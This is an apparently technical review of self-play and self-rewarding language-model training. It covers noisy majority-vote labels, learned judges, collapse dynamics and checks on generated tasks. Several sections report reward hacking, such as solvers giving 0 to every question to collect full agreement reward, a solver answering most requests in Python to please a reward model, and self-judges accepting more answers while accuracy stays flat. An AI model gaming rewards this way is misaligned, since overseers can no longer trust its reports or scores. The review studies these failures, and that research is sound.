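Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar limit with a different method. They repeatedly trained two maths models on labels the models had produced. By the third iteration, the average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for a 1.5B model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for a 7B model. Further iterations added little or lowered the score. In this experiment, the larger model gained more but did not keep improving for longer. Yu and colleagues attribute this limit to accumulated errors in the labels, the explanation doubted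 in the R-Zero paper. They did not test it separately either.

They also measured diversity by having several models write 1,000 requests each and calculating the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. When the prompts drew on a whole dataset of human-written examples, the score reached 29.1. R-Zero's proposer works without examples, so its questions may cover a narrow range from the start. However, the experiment did not follow a proposer through training, so it can't show whether lost diversity causes the decline.

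In VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Chengsong Huang called long-term improvement without a plateau "a significant hurdle". For subjective tasks, Huang suggested adding a third model that judges the answers and improves alongside the other two.

### Systems that judge quality

Before R-Zero, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own answers and learn from the grades. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on a separate reward model. J-Zero retrains its reward model during the self-play loop, and G-Zero replaces grades with a measure of how much a hint changes the model's answer.

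| System | What scores the training answers | Is it frozen or trained? | Who evaluated the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model itself | Trained, since it is the same model | AlpacaEval 2.0's model judge |
| Language Self-Play | A Skywork reward model and a copy of the starting model | Both frozen | GPT-4o |
| G-Zero | No judge; the system prefers answers written with a hint | The hint measure changes with the solver | Known answers and program checks; Qwen3-235B for chat |
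| J-Zero | A Skywork reward model | Trained on pairs from the loop | Known answers and program checks; Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B for open-ended tasks |

All four rely on a model judge for at least part of their evaluation. Most use AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares two systems' answers to a set of general instructions.

### Self-rewarding and its shrinking signal

In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and then follows a second prompt to score them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. The model learns from such pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

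loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ] ),

where x is the prompt, y₊ the chosen answer, y₋ the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to the copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

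Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B for three iterations using its own judgements. The resulting model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and it also became better at judging. But if a model's judgements are biased, for example towards long answers, it will label those answers as preferred and then learn to write more of them.

The training signal also weakens as the model improves, because the chosen and rejected answers in each pair become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking the two answers from different stages of training. The method amplifies the improvement from ordinary self-rewarding, so it doesn't help when there is none.

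A single self-rewarding update can fail if the initial model is poor, but *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that the initial model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations. The remaining error falls roughly as 1/√n with n samples. These guarantees for self-rewarding don't automatically apply to a loop like R-Zero, where a proposer keeps making the questions harder.

### Language Self-Play and its frozen judges

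Language Self-Play adds a proposer, which writes instructions for a solver to answer. The same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both roles, and a frozen reward model scores the responses. In the basic version, the solver's reward is the score and the proposer's reward is the negative of the average score, so the game is zero-sum.

Some runs of this version degenerated. With an older reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful. In response, Kuba and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model rate each exchange on a seven-point checklist and added the rating to both players' rewards. This rewarded the proposer for writing requests that could be answered well.

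The checklist covers whether the request is clear, whether the response is complete and well organised, and whether the user will probably like its style, but not whether the response is true. In one example from the paper, the proposer asks for a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The solver's response gives the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level. The correct figure is about 11 times.

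Kuba and colleagues compared each trained model's AlpacaEval answers with those of the starting model. Ties count separately, and the starting model would win about a third of comparisons against itself. Self-play with the checklist won 40.6% of comparisons, almost the same as the 40.9% won by a model trained with the same reward model on Alpaca, an existing instruction dataset. The basic version of self-play won 40.1%.

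Self-play after training on the Alpaca data raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on the conversational part of the benchmark but fell on a part made up of typical chatbot requests.

Kuba and colleagues found that the choice of reward model mattered a great deal. Higher scores from an older reward model did not lead to better AlpacaEval results, while the newer Skywork model proved reliable. Reward rose during training with both models, so it could not have shown the difference on its own.

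### G-Zero and the effect of a hint

G-Zero's proposer writes a request together with a short hint. The solver first answers without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is in view:

δ = average over tokens of [ log π(token | request) − log π(token | request, hint) ].

If the average log-probability is −0.50 without the hint and −0.56 with it, δ is 0.06. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. If the solver didn't need the hint, δ would be close to zero.

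The solver then answers again with the hint and trains by DPO to prefer that answer to the one it wrote unaided. The system uses only pairs in the lower half of the δ range, because a very large δ can mean that the hint revealed the answer.

But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a helpful one. If the solver correctly answers 19 to the question about the digit 7, a hint to add the two groups of ten would make 19 less likely and raise δ. The paper's theoretical guarantee bounds the gap between the trained model and the best possible one by a term that grows with the number of wrongly ordered pairs, so the result is good only if hinted answers are better most of the time.

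After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose by about 1.5 points to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and by about 1.1 points to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen model gained most on the 2025 AIME, from 7.19% to 12.40%, although less than a tenth of the first round's training pairs were mathematical. Its AlpacaEval score fell slightly, while Llama's rose from 24.12% to 27.86%. The gains are modest, but most were measured using known answers or program checks.

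### J-Zero and a judge that keeps training

J-Zero keeps an outside judge and tries to improve it. It builds some preference pairs by labelling the solver's answers as better than the proposer's. For others, it splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. J-Zero labels the combined answer as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

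Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check these labels. It agreed that the solver's answer was better than the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It agreed with the labels for the combined answers only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration and less than half the time until the fourth, though agreement later reached 70% to 80%. So during the early iterations, half of the judge's training data came from a rule that, by Claude's judgement, was wrong more often than right.

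The judge still improved on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 92.61% to 93.95%. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, its score rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. These gains are better evidence of improvement than a rising reward, because RM-Bench has its own labels.

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
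| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Training with a frozen judge gave about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so most of the benefit came from starting with a good reward model. The versions with frozen and retrained judges stayed close for three iterations before the frozen one levelled off. The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the overall score rose only from 30.55 to 31.67.

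For every method in the comparison, Chu and colleagues stopped training when the average benchmark score began to fall, and kept the version from just before the drop. This gives each method its best result, but it uses outside answers to decide when to stop. Researchers running a loop with no outside data could not tell when performance had peaked.

### Testing judges against known answers

Yu and colleagues tested how easily style misleads judges. They took 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality, and measured how often each judge chose the better answer. GPT-5.1 chose it 54% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 36%, and RM-R1, a dedicated reward model, 47%. When the prompt included explicit criteria, the figures rose to 75%, 75% and 65%. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

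Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a model trains on its own judgements. Qwen3-4B had to answer school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It judged its answers without seeing the solutions, then trained by DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou used the known answers only to check the results.

Over two iterations, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, so the inflation was caused by the judge's reward and not by DPO.

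The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-acceptance rate − accuracy × false-rejection rate.

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. When the model could write out its reasoning and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about nine points. A self-judge is most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

Using several judges helped only partly. Even when judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-play, up from 44% before.

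When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and compare it with the displayed answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, although it got only about 7% of these problems wrong when it solved them alone. The displayed answer was evidently influencing the recomputed solution. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the displayed one, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, and the false-acceptance rate stayed at zero when this method was used as the training reward.

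This safeguard depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If the judge answers independently and accepts only exact matches, its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. That limit was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. R-Zero's proposer targets questions that the solver gets right only about half the time, where the limit would be around 50%.

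## When agreement between answers can replace a correct label

R-Zero kept improving one model even after more than half of its majority-vote labels had become wrong. Wrong labels should train a model toward wrong answers, so some other effect of the training must outweigh them. Researchers disagree about what that effect is and how long it lasts. Most have studied it without a proposer, by training models on human-written problems with the answers hidden.

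### What a vote can teach

Voting works when a solver's mistakes are scattered. Suppose a solver gets a question right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each equally often. A single sample is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 64 samples is correct more than 99% of the time. If training rewards the solver for matching that answer, it learns to give in a single sample the answer it previously needed voting to find.

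Voting fails when most of the mistakes are the same. If the solver is right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, that mistake usually wins the vote, and taking more samples only makes it more likely to win.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the favourable case as a positive generation-verification gap, meaning that correct solutions are hard to produce but easier to recognise. With voting, the gap is the accuracy of the majority answer minus the accuracy of a single sample. As long as the gap is positive, the labels are more accurate on average than the solver's individual answers.

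Training on majority votes tends to narrow the gap in accuracy between the vote and a single answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 23.7 percentage points for single answers but only 2.6 points for a majority vote over 64 answers, which closed most of the gap.

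In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had a model check its own solutions instead of counting votes. The task was Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the solver found ways to exploit them, but they recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just above 60% to over 80%. Its reward was still ungrounded, but calculating the value of one expression is much easier than finding the right expression.

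Even when majority voting produces a wrong label, many of the rewards can still be correct. Suppose a weak solver gives ten answers to the question about the digit 7, whose correct answer is 19. Two are 20, one is 19, and the other seven are all different and wrong. The label is 20, but those seven answers correctly receive zero reward, so seven of the ten rewards are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a run that began with only 37% of its labels correct but 92% of its rewards correct. This protection disappears as the solver becomes more consistent, and if all ten answers were 20, all ten rewards would be wrong.

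### One answer for every question

A solver that answers 0 to every question gets the full majority-vote reward, the same as a solver that answers every question correctly. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, giving the same response to every input is therefore an optimal policy under this reward, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics. This policy is also hard to escape with GRPO, because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group agree.

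Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of human-written problems, using a vote among the model's 32 answers to each question as the label. They also trained it with the true answers for comparison. Voting did about as well as the true answers on the MATH training set and on past AIME problems. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, voting reached 75% of the final performance that true answers gave. At its best, voting roughly doubled the starting model's average score on three held-out tests.

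The DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers continued to improve the model. The self-assigned reward jumped just as test accuracy fell. By then the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop training.

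Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, the model correctly worked out in its reasoning that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and that a wheel with friction had a top speed of τ₀/k. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both questions. All its other attempts at them also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do the science, but the reward depended only on the final answers.

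In the same study, only maths-specialised models improved steadily under majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science before collapsing after about 500 steps, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. However, the base version of that Llama model could learn from majority votes after training on written-out reasoning, and it learned more if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

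R-Zero's agreement filter gives some protection against this kind of collapse, because it would discard any question that the solver always answered with 0.

Some of the early gains may not come from the votes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. When another team gave this model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, which suggests that its training data included many of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model but a different test.

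### Sharpening what the model already believes

He and colleagues argue that majority-vote training can only strengthen the answers a model already prefers. Let p be the probability that the solver gives the majority answer to a question. If training continued until it had fully adapted to the current label, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. The formula is the same whether the answer is correct or not. Real training takes one small step at a time, so it moves only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1, provided that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that each update makes it more likely.

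On this account, training makes the model more reliable if the answers it is most confident in are mostly right, and entrenches its errors if they are mostly wrong.

He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. Voting matched or beat true labels early on, but later the reward kept rising while test scores fell. The team tuned the settings for each of five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and the most stable settings delayed collapse only until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

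Other models collapsed at very different times. Llama-3.1-8B's rewards had lost almost all their accuracy by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by step 200. The rewards of a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed more than 80% accurate. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true labels. He and colleagues therefore suggest using a short majority-vote run, which needs no answer key, to choose a starting model.

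Two of their experiments don't fully fit the idea that training only strengthens existing preferences. In the first, they trained the model on one problem at a time with a confidence reward. Its usual answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases, as that idea would suggest, but training on problems where the most confident answer was usually wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. In the second, they trained the model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority labels were wrong, and its scores on two mathematics competitions still improved.

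Runs with 32 or 128 problems also avoided collapse, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues found that the smaller sets changed the model less overall. A likely reason is that the solver's answers to each problem in a small set soon all agree, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

### How much noise a grader can add

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how much random error policy-gradient training can tolerate. They use Youden's index,

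J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

which is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. A grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has J = 0.90.

J doesn't depend on how often the solver succeeds. On hard tasks, most of the answers this grader accepts may be wrong, but a correct answer still earns 0.90 more than a wrong one on average.

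For a question on which a share p of the solver's answers are wrong, Rad and colleagues derive

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over. Within the positive range, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, which they summarise as "rate, not fate".

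Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise confirmed that the sign of J decides the direction, but real training stops before the slower runs catch up. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were correct programs being rejected and 14.6 when most were wrong programs being accepted.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. Reversing all the results in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability q, the average update is 1 − 2q times what it would be without reversals, before GRPO limits large changes. At q = 0.3, the average update is 40% as large and points in the same direction.

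With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's test score stayed within one percentage point of the clean result, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point. At 40% the score dropped substantially. Reversing individual answers lowered the score more than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual answers reversed, compared with 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.900 without noise.

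In these experiments, the groups to reverse were drawn at random each time, whereas a learned grader tends to repeat the same mistake. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 30-billion-parameter model that predicted their results, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the score then fell while the reward it gave rose. They ran each judge once and did not isolate the cause.

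Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, and that the most dangerous errors are those the solver can learn to trigger. In one experiment they cite, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. The solver did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it didn't earn enough reward.

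Ordinary flaws in test suites can be much less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked training with real test suites that accepted some wrong programs but had a positive J. During training, the share of reward going to these programs fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. Nearly half of this undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a check before training could have identified.

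A wrong majority label looks far worse than any of this. On the question about the digit 7, the wrong answer, 20, beats the correct answer, 19, by six votes to three. The vote rejects every correct answer and accepts six of the seven wrong ones, so J for this question is 0 − 6/7, or about −0.86. Rad and colleagues' equation, which treats each question separately, predicts that the solver will unlearn the correct answer, in agreement with He and colleagues' theorem.

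### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues, including Chengsong Huang, who also worked on R-Zero, argue that it is a mistake to consider each question separately. They cite an earlier majority-vote experiment that raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only moved the solver towards its original majority answers, the vote's accuracy could not have risen this much. The solver must have learned something from one question that helped with another.

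Each update to the weights combines the gradients from all the questions in a batch. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the Qwen3 models' answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the overall effect of wrong labels depends on how their errors add up.

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

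G_vote = (1 − b) × G_true + E,

where G_true is the update that correct labels would have produced and E is at right angles to it. The number b measures shrinkage, which acts much like a lower learning rate. The length of E divided by the length of G_true is the misdirection R, which measures how far the update turns away from the right direction. It satisfies

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

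Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the fraction with wrong labels, s_e is the typical size of one question's error, and s_g is the typical size of one question's true gradient. The alignment ρ_e measures how closely the errors on different questions point in the same direction, and ρ_g measures the same for the true gradients. An alignment of 0 means they are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

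The formula reflects how errors and true gradients add up. Someone who takes 100 one-metre steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 metres from the start, but 100 steps in one direction cover 100 metres. Unrelated errors add up like the random steps, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number. True gradients share a direction, even if only slightly, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to B and overtakes the errors.

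Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and true gradients are equal in size, and the true gradients have an alignment of 0.02. With 256 questions and unrelated errors,

R = √(0.3 / (1 + 255 × 0.02)) = √(0.3 / 6.1) ≈ 0.22.

If the errors instead have an alignment of 0.045, the numerator is multiplied by 1 + 75.8 × 0.045, or about 4.4, and R rises to 0.47. A batch ten times as large helps only in the first case:

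| Alignment of the errors | R with 256 questions | R with 2,560 questions | R in an unlimited batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Without shrinkage, an R of 0.22 turns the update about 13 degrees away from the true direction and an R of 0.47 turns it about 25 degrees, even though both rows have the same number of wrong labels. More data removes unrelated errors but leaves almost all of the misdirection caused by shared errors.

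### Measurements on five models

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed gradient for every answer. This let them calculate the updates that votes and true labels would each produce from the same answers. They compared the directions of the two updates using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

Even two updates based on true labels differ if they come from different questions, so the team used the agreement between such updates as the benchmark. They also estimated how closely votes and true labels would agree without the noise from the choice of questions.

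| Model | True labels compared with true labels | Votes compared with true labels | Votes and true labels, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Sampling error can push the estimates in the last column slightly above 1. The estimates are less certain for the two Llama models, where the intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94. On all five models, however, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the true one, within the margin of error.

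The errors were almost unrelated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority, while the errors had an alignment of 0.0004, about the same as with random rewards. In the first training batch, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority, because the other questions outweighed the wrong labels.

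Wilson and colleagues then reversed some of the true rewards at random when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In a second test, they reversed the same share by a fixed rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The values below are cosine similarities with the true update after removing noise.

| Rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
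| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random reversals didn't change the direction of the update. The rule favoured short answers on every question, which gave the errors an alignment of 0.042 to 0.048, and at 30% the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Misdirection alone can't make the cosine between the two updates negative, so the rule must also have cancelled all of the true signal.

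An ordinary learned reward model scored 0.982, measurably below 1. The deviation is small for one update, but it can add up over many updates if the reward model favours the same kind of answer every time.

Results are more mixed when models train on the solver's own mistakes as labels. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated 30% of labels being replaced, and Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which such labels lowered performance by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

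### Shared errors in long runs and self-made tasks

Wilson and colleagues measured local agreement, which compares two updates from the same version of a model. Local agreement doesn't guarantee that two long training runs will reach the same result, and theirs did not. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. In a separate test at step 10, doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, although the difference was uncertain.

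Small errors may build up across steps. Over nine steps, the errors had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.40 for the true updates and almost zero for random rewards. The total error therefore grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. The team did not analyse what happened after step 20, and the collapses that Shafayat, He and their colleagues studied mostly came hundreds of steps later.

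The two accounts are therefore compatible. Early in training, a capable model makes different mistakes on different questions, so its wrong labels mostly cancel out. Answering 0 to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. If a solver guesses 0 whenever it gets stuck, 0 will sometimes be the majority answer, and each time that guess is rewarded, the solver becomes more likely to guess 0 on every other question. None of these teams measured how closely errors aligned during a collapse, so this explanation still needs testing.

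Wilson and colleagues also used a fixed set of varied, human-written problems. In a self-play loop, the proposer chooses the questions, and its reward can favour questions on which the solver's answers share an error. R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are evenly split. Questions that lead the solver to count something twice can produce that split, so the reward can encourage the proposer to repeat the pattern with digits, multiples or overlapping groups of people. A penalty for similar wording may miss this repetition. Wrong labels on these questions would all train the solver to use the same faulty method, and a larger batch would not help.

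R-Zero's falling label accuracy measures only ε, the fraction of wrong labels. Two loops with the same label accuracy could have very different prospects, depending on whether the mistakes within each loop are related.

A few outside checks can help a lot if they cover the right questions. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected which problems to label, but not when the same number of problems were chosen at random. In another, a system trained on a majority answer only after confirming it with a Lean proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it averaged with true labels.

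## Checking generated tasks before they enter training

A Lean proof or a hand-written label corrects the answer to a task already in training. A self-play loop can also use an outside check earlier, after the proposer writes a task and before the solver learns from it, to keep out tasks that have no definite answer. Absolute Zero does this mainly by running each program twice.

Most attempts to prevent collapse change the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that which tasks enter training matters more. They varied the admission check, which they call a data gate, separately from the rewards.

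### Varying the check and the rewards

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs. The same model acts as the proposer, which writes a function and an input, and as the solver, which predicts the output 16 times. With the check on, a task enters the training pool only if the program runs without an error and gives the same output twice. With the check off, every response that the system can parse enters the pool.

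The solver's reward can be grounded or ungrounded. The grounded reward is 1 if an answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. The ungrounded reward is the share of the 16 answers that match the one being scored, counting itself. If 12 answers are identical, each of them earns 0.75, while an answer that matches no other earns 1/16.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight fresh attempts. Attempts are graded against Python's output in the grounded version and against the output the proposer claimed for its program in the ungrounded version.

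Python complicates the experiment because some programs give different outputs on different runs and the model has already seen a great deal of Python. The team therefore repeated the runs in a small invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ADD(x, y)) means "if x is greater than y, subtract y from x, otherwise add them", and gives 3 for x = 5 and y = 2. An expression either fails or always gives the same whole number for the same input. The admission check tries each expression on 25 pairs of values and rejects it if it fails on any pair, for instance by dividing by zero.

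| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Check | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
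| Ungrounded | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the outcome depended on whether generated tasks were checked. With the check on, a solver rewarded only for agreement scored within four points of one rewarded for correct answers. With it off, even a solver trained on fully grounded rewards ended near zero. Pu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the models on predicting inputs and writing code.

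The small-language results are less clear. Each score comes from 150 questions, so a score near 0.55 has a margin of error of about eight points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for chance to explain, but the rises from 0.53 to about 0.6 could be partly chance.

### Two routes to collapse

For solvers rewarded for agreement, Pu and colleagues track the gap between average reward and true accuracy. In the unchecked Python runs, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so nearly all the answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Once all 16 answers agree, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the reward no longer provides a signal to correct the model. The two agreement-rewarded solvers also got worse in the small language, so Python's quirks can't be the only cause.

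When the reward is based on agreement among answers, bad tasks can do harm because 16 identical answers to a meaningless question earn the full reward.

Solvers with a grounded reward failed for a different reason. Without the check, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on the order of items in a set, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. For example, a program might put "cat" and "dog" into a Python set and then turn the set into a list. The order of the words can change from one run to the next, so even a perfect solver will often miss the recorded output. The reward was then a poor measure of whether the solver had understood the program.

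I doubt that unpredictable outputs are the whole explanation. Random grading errors mostly slow learning down, but this model fell from 0.14 to almost nothing, which suggests errors that all push the model in the same direction. Programs that crash are one possible source of such errors. They have no output, and Pu and colleagues don't say what the system compares the solver's answers with instead. If it used the same stand-in value every time, the solver could learn to give that value for every question.

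### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

Both Python runs that left tasks unchecked and rewarded the solver for agreement ended near zero, but the run collapsed sooner when Python's true outputs determined the proposer's reward. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing clean, well-structured programs. The solver's answers to such programs converge quickly, and the agreement reward doesn't depend on whether they converge on the right answer. With the check on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

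This explanation is hard to reconcile with another claim in the paper, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. A simpler explanation may be that training steers the grounded proposer towards programs that the solver misjudges, because its reward is highest when Python marks all the solver's answers wrong. On those programs, rewarding agreement reinforces a wrong answer. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

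The effect is also uncertain because it rests on the speed of two single runs, and the final scores in the small language showed the opposite, with 0.38 for the grounded proposer and 0.18 for the ungrounded one.

### A check that leaks

Pu and colleagues then deliberately weakened the check. They admitted every program that passed and a fixed share, from 0% to 100%, of those that failed. They used the ungrounded reward for both roles.

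At a 5% leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new tasks of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on the new tasks was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but it was 0.004 at 40%. An average that included other and easier tests was 0.329 at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below that value only at a 70% leak.

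A 5% leak means that one failing program in 20 gets in, which is different from 5% of the training tasks being bad. If a fraction f of proposals fail and a fraction ε of those leak through, the bad share of admitted tasks is

εf / (εf + 1 − f).

If the check lets through 5% of broken programs, they make up about 5% of the accepted tasks when half the proposals are broken, and 31% when nine-tenths are. With a 40% leak, the shares are 29% and 78%. A constant leak therefore does more harm as the proposer drifts towards broken programs. Pu and colleagues blame this kind of feedback loop for the sudden collapse.

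They also compare the result with Rad and colleagues' theory, in which learning continues as long as Youden's index is positive. This check's index is 1 − ε, or 0.6 at the point of collapse, so they conclude that self-play tolerates much less noise than the theory suggests. The comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues' index describes a grader of answers. The grader here was a vote among the solver's own answers, which can have a negative index even when the check works perfectly.

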